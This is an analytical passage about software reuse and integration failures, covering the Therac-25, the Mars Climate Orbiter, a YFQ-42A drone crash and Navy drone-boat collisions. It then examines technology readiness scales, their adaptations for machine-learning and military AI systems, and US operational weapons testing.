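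A test with fast, practised operators could have revealed the fault. After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers ran the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist reproduced it by working with the operator and practising until he could edit quickly enough. Ordinary use was a poor substitute for such testing. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients on the machine over two years before its first serious accident. Even if those patients are counted as independent trials, 500 without an accident are consistent with an accident rate of up to about 0.6% per patient (the 95% upper bound).

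The Therac-20 allows a rare comparison with the Therac-25. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses blew and its breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever new students began to use it. After hearing about the Therac-25, the school's physicist found that unusual editing sequences triggered the same software error on his machine. The error was only a nuisance there because protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. The two machines differed in other ways as well, but the comparison shows that hardware can determine whether a software error kills a patient.

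It also suggests a test that doesn't require finding the bug first. Engineers could have forced the software to choose the wrong settings and checked whether anything else stopped the beam from firing. The Therac-20 would presumably have passed and the Therac-25 failed.

Leveson and Turner likewise call it naive to assume that reused software is safer because it has already been used extensively, and they warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on one coding error. In their experience, most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, such as an overlooked condition in the environment, rather than from coding errors. The later Ariane 5 failure fits that description well. Engineers also cannot count on separate hardware to catch software errors, as it did in the Therac-20. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson notes that software often controls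 the hardware backups that remain.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, as it arrived at Mars after a nine-month journey. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the navigation team had assumed that the spacecraft inherited much of its hardware and software from Mars Global Surveyor, which was already orbiting the planet. The team had joined shortly before launch and had taken no part in testing the ground software.

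One difference was that the older spacecraft had symmetrical solar arrays, while the new one's was asymmetrical, so the pressure of sunlight tended to turn the new spacecraft. Flywheels absorbed this turning, and thrusters had to fire occasionally to slow the flywheels down. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigation team.

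Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Ground software calculated the size of the push and passed it to the navigators' program. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software supplied pound-seconds. Since one pound of force is 4.45 newtons, the navigators' program counted less than a quarter of each push. The spacecraft was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest approach, but it passed at about 57 km, and it could not survive below 80 km.

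An end-to-end test of the ground software against its interface specification would have revealed the wrong units, but the board found that such a test did not appear to have been done. The spacecraft also made the same calculation correctly on board and sent the results to Earth, so comparing them with the ground software's results during the flight might have revealed the error too. The navigators did not learn of these results until long after launch.

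Formatting errors made the ground files unusable for four months. Within about a week of the first usable files in April 1999, the navigators noticed discrepancies in the numbers. But the radio measurements could directly detect only motion along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The team discussed the discrepancies by email instead of filing them in the formal problem-tracking system.

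This case is a less pure example of an integration hazard than Ariane 5 because the ground software violated its specification. That is a component fault, and checking that program alone would have found it. The change of platform made the error build up roughly ten times as fast as it would have at the firing rate the navigators expected.

### The YFQ-42A drone aircraft

A YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force to accompany crewed fighters, crashed on 6 April 2026. An autopilot error caused the crash, but the autopilot was neither reused software nor the AI meant to carry out missions.

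General Atomics has an extensively tested autopilot. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, reports the company's figures of close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million flight hours, accumulated on long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard. For the new jet, the company designed a different autopilot that could handle sharp turns without overstressing the airframe, but it had made only about 43 flights. The company therefore avoided the mistake made with Ariane 5, where engineers kept old software for a new kind of flight, but it gave up the old autopilot's long record. Even 43 flights without a crash would have left a 95% upper bound of about 7% on the chance of a crash per flight.

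A YFQ-42A jet crashed soon after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). The crash injured no one but destroyed the aircraft. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, reviewed the change with the Air Force and resumed flights on 21 May.

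That explanation is too short to identify the missing test. The autopilot may have received incorrect figures for the aircraft, or it may have miscalculated from correct ones. Engineers could check for both on the ground by weighing and balancing the aircraft with different loads of fuel and equipment, then comparing the results with the autopilot's values. If the values were correct but the autopilot responded to them badly, only a simulation or a flight would show it.

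Two other companies, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, are developing the mission software, or "AI pilot", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). The AI pilot takes broad directions from a person and passes commands to the flight software, which includes the autopilot and handles the basics of flying. An evaluator could have given the AI pilot a perfect score without learning anything about the autopilot's figures for weight and balance. The crash is therefore relevant to deployment readiness even though no AI model is known to have failed.

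### Drone boats in US Navy tests

In July 2025, two drone boats collided during a US Navy test off California. Reuters obtained videos and reported the accident that August. A boat made by Saronic stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a boat made by BlackSea hit the side of the stalled boat, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water.

The cause is much less certain than in the older cases. Reuters, citing one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter, attributes this collision and an earlier accident to software failures combined with human error, including communication breakdowns between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. In the earlier accident, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Maritime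 Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that someone had accidentally sent a command that turned on the engine.

Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon had since paused a contract with L3Harris, whose autonomy software controlled some of the vessels. The pause does not establish that the software caused the collision, and L3Harris says it stands behind the product's safety.

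Earlier tests had been successful. In April 2025 the Navy's procurement unit for such boats publicly praised a demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels, and by August BlackSea had delivered more than 100 of these boats. The July test brought together boats from rival makers and autonomy software from outside suppliers. If the anonymous account is right, an appropriate test would have delayed or cut the connection between a boat and its autonomy software while other boats were moving nearby, because the effects of a failed connection can't be observed in a demonstration where it works.

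A Navy exercise two months before the collision had gone wrong in a similar way. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), an article about the defence company Anduril, covers the exercise, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to the company, relays the main facts. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that used Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice, when boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, finishing at 9 a.m. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* says that more than a dozen boats failed.

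A boat that goes idle when it receives an input it can't accept can block other boats in its group, as happened in the July collision, although idling may well be the safest response for a boat operating alone. Ariane 5's guidance units also stopped by design, which was safe only if something else could take over. Engineers therefore need to test this kind of response with the whole fleet on the water, including the crewed vessels.

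Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and do not indicate an underlying flaw in its technology. When Reuters documented failures of the company's drones, a spokesperson called them "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. She said the company pushes its systems to the limit to learn from the results and improve them.

This is a reasonable defence of test failures in general. A test programme that never produced a failure would probably be too easy, and the Air Force similarly argued, about the YFQ-42A, that it is better to accept risks during testing than in operations. But the defence doesn't address the warnings from four sailors in the Navy's follow-up report, or the report's statement that company representatives had misguided the military. If people around a test misunderstand what a system can do, the test may endanger them even if engineers learn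 from it. The Navy maintains that it handled the exercise safely.

### Counting the transfers that went well

Accident reports cannot show how often moving software to a new platform leads to failure, because boards don't investigate successful flights. The reports above would be equally convincing whether the cases came from ten transfers, which would make moving software look reckless, or from 5,000, which would put the failure rate at about 0.1%.

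The lack of successes for comparison also weakens claims about causes. Suppose that in nine out of ten failed transfers, nobody had tested the software under the new conditions. If the same were true of nine out of ten successful transfers, the missing test would not distinguish the two groups. The *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) records that NASA, after losing several spacecraft in 1999, asked the team to study successes alongside failures. NASA listed the failed Mars Climate Orbiter next to the successful Mars Global Surveyor, and the failed Mars Polar Lander next to the successful Pathfinder. Six missions are still too few to estimate a rate.

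Hindsight also makes the right test seem obvious. Investigators know which number overflowed, but the engineers had to choose from a long list of possible tests. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledges that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of potential failures. Hindsight is less of a problem when the missing test was a general one. Engineers could think to run the guidance unit on the planned trajectory without suspecting a 16-bit conversion, or to check a program's output against its specification without suspecting that it was in pounds. Hindsight is more of a problem for the Therac-25, where testers would have had to think of typing speed.

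Some transfers have gone well. General Atomics' standard autopilot built up its millions of hours on more than one kind of long-endurance drone. The company also says it has demonstrated its software architecture in flight tests on multiple airframes, though it does not say how many attempts failed or how much adaptation each aircraft needed. OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025), an entry in a database of news reports about AI, includes a headline about Lattice's perfect score in a test against drones, about six months after the boats went idle. Shooting down drones is a different task on different equipment, so neither result contradicts or predicts the other.

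A count of attempts is more informative than a list of successes. In the *RAPTOR* experiment, researchers tried one flight-control policy on ten small quadrotors, and it flew all ten. Even if those ten were a random sample of the aircraft that people might want to fly, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 26%.

The Air Force programme could produce similar evidence for much larger aircraft. It has two candidate airframes, the YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, and two suppliers of mission software, which is separate from the autopilot. If the Air Force recorded every pairing of software and airframe it tried, including the changes each one needed and the faults that appeared, analysts could compare the number of failures with the number of pairings tried, which is rarely possible.

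## Readiness scales in engineering and their versions for AI

Engineers usually ask experts to rate a technology's maturity, because an organisation that must decide this year whether to put software on a new aircraft can't wait for a count of past transfers. The standard scale is the technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the finished system has worked in operation). A TRL summarises the tests a technology has already passed, so it is a poor guide to deployments unlike those tests.

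### The nine levels

The idea of TRLs came from NASA in the mid-1970s. The NASA engineer Steven Hirshorn told a workshop for the US Army that a later white paper by John Mankins made TRLs part of the agency's culture (National Academies, *Integration Readiness Levels*, 2024). The definitions below condense NASA's wording as given in *A Semiautomated Classification System for Producing Service Directories*, a maturity study of health-care software. The right-hand column applies them to the hypothetical bridge-inspection drone. A breadboard is a rough working assembly of parts.

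| TRL | Definition | Possible evidence for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Published work relates an object's apparent size to its distance |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | A written plan to steer a drone by such estimates |
| 3 | Proof of concept by analysis and experiment | A model estimates distances in stored photographs |
| 4 | Component or breadboard validated in a laboratory | Camera, computer and model work together on a bench |
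| 5 | Component or breadboard validated in a relevant environment | The same equipment, carried by hand, gives correct distances at a bridge |
| 6 | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | A prototype drone approaches a test wall outdoors |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in the operating environment (for NASA, space) | The prototype inspects a bridge that is open to traffic |
| 8 | Actual system completed and qualified by test | The finished drone passes a test of every requirement |
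| 9 | Actual system proven in successful operations | The finished drone inspects bridges for customers |

From level 4 upwards, the tested object becomes more complete and the conditions more realistic, but the definitions don't set a required success rate. A drone that touches the structure on 3% of its flights and one that touches it on 10% could both reach TRL 9 if their owner considers the operations successful. The definition of TRL 9 also doesn't specify how many missions are needed. After a single successful mission, the upper bound on the chance that the next one fails would be 95%, at 95% confidence.

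### How experts arrive at a rating

Assessors choose the technologies to rate, collect the test records for each, and assign the highest level that the records support. The handbook of the European space standards body, ECSS (2017), applies TRLs to technologies that perform a critical function and covers independent verification of the ratings. The choice of technologies matters because if the bridge firm lists the vision model and the airframe separately, it may never rate the two together.

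The medical review *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* is a small example of the procedure. Two reviewers independently rated published studies using levels adapted for machine learning. They counted only what each study explicitly reported and, when unsure, chose the lower of two adjacent levels. A system tested on old patient records reached level 4. Level 6 required newly collected data, a stated protocol and interaction with clinicians. The reviewers warn that these ratings do not measure scientific quality, since a study at a low level may be better science than one at a higher level.

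Even NASA had trouble applying its definitions consistently, because people could interpret them differently and the guidance was spread over several documents (NASA, 2023). A working group began examining the problem in 2014–15, and NASA published a best-practice guide in 2020–21. Allen Farrington of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory told the Army workshop that his laboratory had stopped using readiness numbers. Its reviewers instead describe a technology's state in words.

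The term "relevant environment" leaves the most room for interpretation, and assessors may be under pressure to interpret it generously because large customers often require TRL 6 before a design is settled. One member of the workshop's planning committee described the Pentagon's use of TRLs as an "up-down vote" on which money and careers depend. Hirshorn thinks decision-makers should use the number as a description of risk, not as a gate. He also recommends a second rating for how hard the technology will be to mature further, since one technology at TRL 5 may be a month away from use and another a decade away.

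### When proven technology moves

Suppose the firm's old 6 kg drone has inspected customers' bridges for a year and earned TRL 9. The firm then puts the unchanged model on the 2 kg drone with the wider lens. Does the rating carry over to the new drone?

According to NASA's guidance on technology assessment, a supposedly new technology is sometimes a heritage system (one with a record of use) placed in a different architecture and operated in a different environment. Under NASA's rule, such a system loses its high rating. The lighter drone changes both architecture and environment, so the firm can no longer claim TRL 9.

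The definitions suggest that the rating should fall to level 5 or lower. The firm has never flown a prototype of the new combination, which rules out level 6 and above. It has validated one component, the model, on real bridges, which could justify level 5, but that is generous because the model has never received an image from the new camera. A strict assessor would start at level 3 and ask for a bench test.

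To regain level 6, the firm would have to fly the new drone in a relevant environment. A test flight toward a pillar at normal speed would expose the late-braking hazard that the new lens creates, but the drone could pass despite the hazard if the assessor accepts a hover test well away from the pillar.

The rule would also have applied to the guidance unit that Ariane 5 reused from Ariane 4. Because Ariane 5 had a new trajectory, the unit would have lost its qualified status until it passed new tests. But the rule only works if someone treats the new trajectory as a change of environment, and the Ariane partners had left that trajectory out of the unit's specification.

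### Rating the joints

TRLs rate technologies one at a time, which leaves out how they fit together. The engineer Brian Sauser, who helped to create integration readiness levels (IRLs), told the workshop that he wanted a common language for comparing the integration of two technologies at different TRLs. He based the idea on a seven-layer model of how computer networks communicate. In his account, integration has three requirements:

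- An interface connects the parts. The drone's camera can send frames to the computer.
- Through the interface, the parts can influence each other. A new frame changes the model's steering commands.
- The parts are compatible, so that they work together without modification or conversion. The size of a pillar in the image means the same distance to the model as it does to the camera.

The new lens breaks compatibility but leaves the interface and the interaction intact, so a technician who plugs in the camera and watches the drone respond to its images would see nothing wrong.

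An IRL can therefore describe the hazard that a TRL for each part omits, but the assessor still has to know that focal length matters to the model. At the workshop, David Van Wie, who works on hypersonic systems at Johns Hopkins University, made the related criticism that IRLs do not adequately cover the robustness of the integrated parts or the uncertainties of the environment.

NASA mostly manages integration by other means. Engineers write interface control documents, which list what must pass between two parts, and check off each requirement as tests verify it. They also test the parts together. These documents have the same weakness as the ratings, because engineers can check only the entries someone wrote. If the document for the bridge drone lists the camera's resolution and frame rate but omits its focal length, the new camera will meet every requirement in it. For this reason, industry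 speakers at the workshop recommended testing interfaces early. A Lockheed Martin executive put systems engineering, integration and testing at about 25–30% of a programme's budget, while a retired Boeing executive put integration work at 10–15%.

Integration levels are not as widely used as TRLs. The Army did not formally use them at the time of the workshop, and of the 41 readiness and maturity scales Hirshorn counted, TRL was the only one NASA had written into policy. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), a guide to moving new defence technology into use, has five readiness scales but none devoted to integration. The five cover technology, manufacturing, buyers' commitment, requirements and users' readiness.

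The workshop's two AI specialists were unenthusiastic too. Scott Fisher, who had led integration for the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, thought generic IRLs were unhelpful for AI and wanted versions for particular kinds of AI work. Captain Xavier Lugo, who led a Pentagon task force on AI, said that "an 8 in hardware doesn't mean the same in AI". He also expected existing tests to catch most integration problems. Both still saw some use for IRLs as a shared vocabulary.

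### Why the arithmetic misleads

Sauser and colleagues combined the two kinds of rating into a system readiness level (SRL). Each TRL and IRL is first divided by 9, which puts it on a scale that ends at 1. The score for part i is then

SRLᵢ = average of IRLᵢⱼ × TRLⱼ,

where j runs over part i itself and every part connected to it, and a part's integration with itself counts as 1. The system's score is the average over its parts.

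If two parts are both at TRL 9 but their interface is at IRL 3, each part counts 1 for itself and 3/9 for the other part. Each therefore scores (1 + 3/9)/2, or about 0.67, and the system gets the same score. A rule that takes the lowest rating would give 3 out of 9. The average makes the system look two-thirds ready, although the two parts have barely begun to work together.

The average becomes more misleading as the system grows. Suppose ten parts are all at TRL 9 and every pair has an interface. If 44 of the 45 interfaces are at IRL 9 and one is at IRL 3, the two parts it connects score about 0.93, the others score 1, and the system scores 0.987. The drone would still hit the pillar if the weak interface were the one between the camera and the vision model.

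The engineer Edouard Kujawski raised the more basic objection that readiness levels are ordinal. They rank technologies but don't establish that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 7 to 8, so multiplying and averaging them has no clear meaning. Renumbering the levels can change which system scores higher, even if the levels stay in the same order. The two-part system above scores 0.67, while a second system whose parts and interface are all at level 7 scores 0.69. If level 3 counts as 4 and level 4 as 4.5, with the other levels unchanged, the first system rises to 0.72 and overtakes the second.

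A defender could reply that the score is only a rough way to follow one programme over time. Sauser himself calls readiness levels soft metrics, which rest on judgement and need a written explanation. He recommends tying each level to engineering outputs such as test reports. That would make the ratings more trustworthy, but it wouldn't show that the levels are evenly spaced. When the workshop discussed a formula, Hirshorn considered it neither practical nor useful. Jane Pinelis of Johns Hopkins University added that the right weights differ between missions, so using one equation for all of them could be dangerous.

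Taking the lowest rating avoids multiplying ratings and prevents strong parts from hiding a weak interface. However, it assumes that a 3 for integration is comparable to a 3 for technology. It also gives a system with one poor interface the same result as a system with forty, so it is better for deciding whether to stop than for measuring how much work remains.

### Levels for machine learning

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts NASA's readiness scale for use with trained models. The scale begins at Level 0 with theory. Levels 1 to 4 take an idea from sample data through simulation and cleaner code to a demonstration on real data. At Level 5 the research team hands the work over to product developers, who at Level 6 write code fit for users and decide where the model will run. Level 7 is integration with existing systems,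 Level 8 is testing of the final form under expected conditions, and Level 9 is deployment with monitoring.

Each level ends with a review. The head of the research team is the only reviewer at Level 0, but by Level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Reviewers either pass the technology or list the work that remains. They also see a risk estimate for each requirement, calculated by multiplying the probability of failure by a value from 1 to 10. This range is narrow for physical systems, because a requirement that keeps a drone from falling onto traffic can count at most ten times as much as one that keeps it from scraping a wall.

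Projects can also move backwards, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. Engineers may discover a gap during integration, or a review may send one component back for more research. After deployment, any change to a component or module must send the work back to Level 7 or earlier. This requirement resembles NASA's rule on heritage systems, except that a change of setting alone doesn't trigger a return. If the bridge firm replaces the camera, it must return to Level 7. If it keeps the drone but replaces its test pilots with contract inspectors, it doesn't have to return, because no component has changed, and it would have to rely on its regular reviews to notice a problem.

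At Level 7, Lavin and colleagues recommend comparing successive versions of a model on a fixed "golden dataset". If the firm's dataset contains images from the old camera, the unchanged model will get the same results as before. They also recommend metamorphic tests, which check whether related inputs give suitably related outputs. For example, halving the distance to a pillar should halve the estimate. The model will pass this test even with the new lens, because it overestimates every distance by the same ratio. The drone could therefore pass both tests and still hit the pillar. The framework also calls for tests of critical scenarios at this level, and the drone would fail such a test, provided the firm ran it with the new camera and the real aircraft.

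A card that accompanies the technology through the levels could give an earlier warning. The paper's example card is for a Level 4 tool that classifies the five main brain cancers from images of brain tissue with an accuracy above 0.97. The card records the assumption that training and production images come from exactly the same sensors, and states that a new imaging source requires retraining the full model. A similar card for the drone would have stated that the firm should not change the lens without retraining.

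This framework therefore only partly rates how well a system fits its platform. Level 6 considers computing hardware and Level 7 covers integration, but most of the prescribed tests concern software and data. The framework would cover stopping distance only if the firm wrote it into the requirements. The overall rating also has a gap, because a system takes the level of its lowest part. A proven model, camera and airframe would together rate 9 unless the firm applied the rule about changes.

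The evidence for the framework comes from projects in which its creators took part. In one project, an inspection tool for manufacturers had a balance between false alarms and missed defects that shifted from one deployment to another, and the team added a check for this. In another, a camera network for detecting meteors had false detections caused by fireflies and other insects at stations in Australia and New Zealand. These are useful examples of how settings affect a model, but they can't show that the levels caused the projects to succeed, because no similar teams worked without the levels. Statements that a team would probably have missed a problem without the reviews are plausible guesses. The paper compares the framework to a pilot's checklist rather than an autopilot.

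### Five gates for military AI

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, start from a weakness of TRLs. An AI model can reach TRL 7 in a successful field demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five criteria that an AI-enabled military system must meet in addition to the usual stages:

- Alignment means that the system's behaviour stays within its commanders' goals, rules and ethical limits.
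- Justified confidence requires test evidence, across varied and stressful conditions, that the system works within an acceptable level of risk.
- Governance covers accountability, control of model versions, monitoring and a way to shut the system down.
- Data readiness asks whether the training and test data represent the conditions of use.
- Human readiness concerns the training and procedures of the people who will use the system.

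A system must meet a minimum standard on each criterion, so excellent data can't compensate for a lack of governance. A commander may still deploy a system that falls short if the need is urgent, but the shortfall would be on record. Browne and Bailey also want an independent team to make the assessment, because developers tend to be optimistic about their own products.

The paper sets few numerical thresholds. For instance, it would hold back a language model that invents facts in 10% of trials until developers reduced the rate to a level acceptable for the mission, but it doesn't specify that level. This is reasonable, since an error that an analyst will check is less serious than an error in aiming a weapon. However, two assessors could disagree about whether a system passes based on the same results.

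No gate is devoted to fit with the platform. Data readiness comes closest, since Browne and Bailey would give a drone a low rating for winter operations if its model had trained only on summer images. The same reasoning applies to a model trained only on images from the old lens. But even with perfect data, the lighter drone might be unable to stop in a gust. Justified confidence includes behaviour "in interaction with other systems", so a thorough assessor could test braking under that heading. The paper appears to leave most physical integration to the TRL stages, which it keeps and describes as emphasising integration milestones.

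The gates are supported by argument and have not been tried on a fielded system. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) applied the same five criteria to hypothetical AI systems and found that many with high TRLs fell short. This result was likely from the start, since the criteria cover matters that TRLs leave out. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), who review this work in *RAIL*, add that Browne and his co-authors interviewed defence experts, who considered the TRL an ineffective metric for AI. The interviews provide informed opinion about a gap in the old scale, but they don't establish that the new one fills it.

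### A classifier that assigns the ratings

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so Vasquez and colleagues built RAIL, a set of language-model agents that rates an AI project from a written description. Its nine-level scale combines three earlier scales, including one by Lavin and colleagues.

One agent reads the description and assigns a level, ℓ, according to the most realistic environment in which the project has demonstrated results. Six other agents look for specific deficiencies, in the specification, the existence of data, data quality, the legality of data use, expert knowledge and the learning method. Each agent returns a cap of 9 (no stated problem), 6 or 4. Ordinary program code then computes

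rating = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ),

where c₁ to c₆ are the caps, and ρ is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 otherwise. Suppose a project has run a pilot, so that ℓ = 7, but has an unresolved legal problem with its data, for which the cap is 4. Its rating is 4, however impressive the pilot was. A final agent reviews the result and can lower it but never raise it.

RAIL's treatment of scope is helpful for reused models. It draws on AI Watch, an earlier European Commission project, which showed that AI reaches high readiness only in narrow applications. A rating therefore has to specify how general the claim is. Because RAIL rates the claim as described, "this model steers our 6 kg drone in dry daylight" might deserve a 9, while "this model steers inspection drones" might deserve a 4 on the same evidence. A project also doesn't inherit the maturity of a ready-made component,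 so a model's record on one drone would not transfer to another.

The six checks do not cover fit with the platform. Fit affects the rating only through ℓ, since level 4 requires parts that work together in a controlled environment and level 7 requires a prototype in operation. RAIL imposes a cap only for problems stated in the text. If the bridge firm reports a successful pilot and says nothing about gusts or stopping distance, it loses no points, so a firm that reports a weakness could receive a lower rating than one that never looked for it.

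The experiment covered ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican research centre. The researchers compared RAIL with a single prompt to the same language model, using three different scales:

| Method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, single prompt | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| TRL adapted for AI, single prompt | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| RAIL's scale, single prompt | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| RAIL's scale, full set of agents | 4.5 | 3–5 |

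Six theses scored 7 on the adapted TRL, the level for prototypes in operation. One of them described reconstructing a single physical object with a real camera. The model's output included the caveat that one object was little evidence of wider use, but still rated the thesis 7. RAIL rated it 5. In a thesis on detecting tomatoes, RAIL's data-quality agent found a statement that the single prompt had missed, which said the validation data had unbalanced classes, and lowered the rating from 5 to 4. The full procedure took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for a single prompt.

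RAIL's accuracy is unknown because no experts had rated the theses. Vasquez and colleagues acknowledge this and say they examined only how well the methods agree and how they reach their results. The lower averages are plausible, since student theses rarely describe systems that are nearly ready for deployment, but a program that rated everything at 1 would also avoid overestimates. The comparison shows that changing the scale can move the average by 1.5 levels even with the same model and documents.

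Vasquez and colleagues summarise a comparison of an earlier automatic assistant with experts. The assistant matched the experts' TRL exactly for four of eight prototypes and came within one level for three more. With so few prototypes, the 95% interval for exact agreement runs from about 16% to 84%. Agreement with experts also doesn't show whether the experts' ratings were good predictions.

Other scales continue to appear. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) proposes nine levels for the written instructions that companies give to language models, with minimum thresholds so that high scores on some dimensions can't make up for a low score on another. A firm could soon rate its drone's model, prompt, data and operators separately and still have no rating for how they work together.

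### Do high ratings mean fewer failures?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, has long pressed the Pentagon to use TRLs. Mike Sullivan, a former GAO director, told the Army workshop that technologies at lower levels carry more risks and unknowns, and that these shrink around levels 6 and 7. GAO recommended letting managers refuse immature technology and requiring TRL 7 before committing to a product.

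GAO was mainly concerned with the outcomes of weapons programmes, especially cost and delays. Even a strong association between low TRLs and cost growth would not show that low TRLs predict accidents, since a programme can deliver an unsafe aircraft on time and within budget. It also would not prove that immature technology caused the extra cost. Ambitious programmes tend to choose newer technology, but they may overrun for other reasons, such as having more parts to integrate or a less certain purpose.

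Practitioners' experience of the ratings is mixed. Paul Terzulli, an Army official responsible for integrating sensors and electronic warfare equipment, had seen assessors both overestimate and underestimate the maturity of technologies. In his experience, the errors depended mainly on the complexity of the system the technology was joining. Such errors would be expected from a rating that ignores that system. The chief scientist of an atomic-clock maker said his company paid attention to TRLs only when a contract required it, and otherwise relied on his and his physicists' judgement.

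None of the AI scales described here comes with a comparison between its ratings and later failures. Such a comparison would need assessors to rate systems before deployment and investigators who don't know the ratings to count failures afterwards. If 10% of highly rated systems and 20% of poorly rated ones failed, researchers would need about 200 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

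Using the ratings as gates makes this harder. If an organisation deploys only systems rated 8 or 9, nobody can tell whether systems rated 5 would have done worse in use. Browne and Bailey's proposal could supply some of the missing cases, because it lets commanders knowingly deploy a system that has failed a gate. Investigators could compare those systems with others that passed every gate. But systems deployed in an emergency probably face harder conditions and might fail more often for that reason alone, so investigators would have to allow for this.

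## Staged testing in military procurement

US law requires ordinary troops to test a major weapon under conditions close to combat before it enters full production. This comes closer than any readiness rating scale to testing a whole system with its users in its setting, and it often reveals problems that remained after earlier stages. But the Pentagon developed the method for equipment that changes slowly. It has since cut the office that oversees these tests, and it now wants its forces to have new AI models within 30 days of their release.

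### The sequence of tests

According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of why so many weapons break down too often, contractors test first, starting with components and subsystems and continuing until they deliver prototypes. Government developmental tests then check whether the prototype meets its technical specification. At a readiness review, officials decide whether the system and the test plan are ready for a field trial, known as the operational test. A test agency independent of the programme's managers then runs it.

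US law defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use "by typical military users". Testers judge these qualities:

- Effectiveness is how well representative personnel can accomplish the mission with the system in the environment where they will use it.
- Suitability is how well the system holds up in everyday service. It covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training and compatibility with other equipment.
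- Survivability is the system's ability to avoid or withstand attack, including cyberattack.

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational tests for the programmes on its oversight list. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals such as rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, and its director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

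In a developmental test of the bridge firm's drone, engineers would measure whether it stops within 4 m, as its specification requires. In an operational test, contract inspectors who had just finished their short course would use it to survey a bridge in use on an ordinary windy day. The drone might stop within 4 m every time and still fail the operational test, for instance because the inspectors grab the controls whenever it pauses to recover from a gust. Similarly, DOT&E (2012) says that meeting technical requirements is necessary but not sufficient for a weapon to succeed in combat, and that the office had seen many official performance requirements that were of little use to an evaluator.

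### What operational tests find

The best statistics concern reliability, which is a system's ability to perform its mission without failure under stated conditions. The National Research Council collected several counts, and the right-hand column below shows each one converted to the share that missed the requirement.

| Period | What the count covers | Missed the reliability requirement |
|---|---|---|
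| Since 1985 | 170 systems under DOT&E | 30% |
| 1985–1990 | Operational tests of the largest programmes | 59% |
| 1996–2000 | Operational tests of the largest programmes | 80% |
| 1997–2006 | The Army's largest systems | About two thirds |
| 2006–2011 | 52 evaluations that DOT&E sent to Congress | 50% |
| Fiscal 2011 | 15 systems | 60% |

The counts differ in what they include, so they can't be combined into one rate. The 2011 figure is also imprecise, because 9 failures among 15 systems are consistent with a long-run rate from about 32% to 84%. But even the lowest figure in the table is high for systems that were approaching full production.

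A programme normally reaches its operational test only after developmental testing and a readiness review. Failure rates like these therefore mean that either earlier tests missed problems or officials let programmes proceed with known problems. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), a study of 115 delayed programmes, helps distinguish these explanations. In 87 programmes, testing revealed performance problems that engineers had to fix before work could continue. These problems appeared only in developmental tests in 38 programmes, only in operational tests in 17, and in both in 32. So operational testing was the first stage to reveal a delaying problem in at least 17 programmes, about 15% of the sample. In the other 32, the problems found in operational tests could include faults that developmental tests had already revealed but nobody had fixed.

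DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* describes problems that only an operational test could have revealed, because the consequences of a weakness became clear only when troops used the system for its real purpose. Without the test, the armed services would have discovered these problems in operational use.

The statistics show that field tests find many problems that earlier stages miss, but not how many of those problems come from the way parts fit together. A missed reliability requirement can come from a component fault rather than an integration hazard, as when a gearbox wears out after half its required life.

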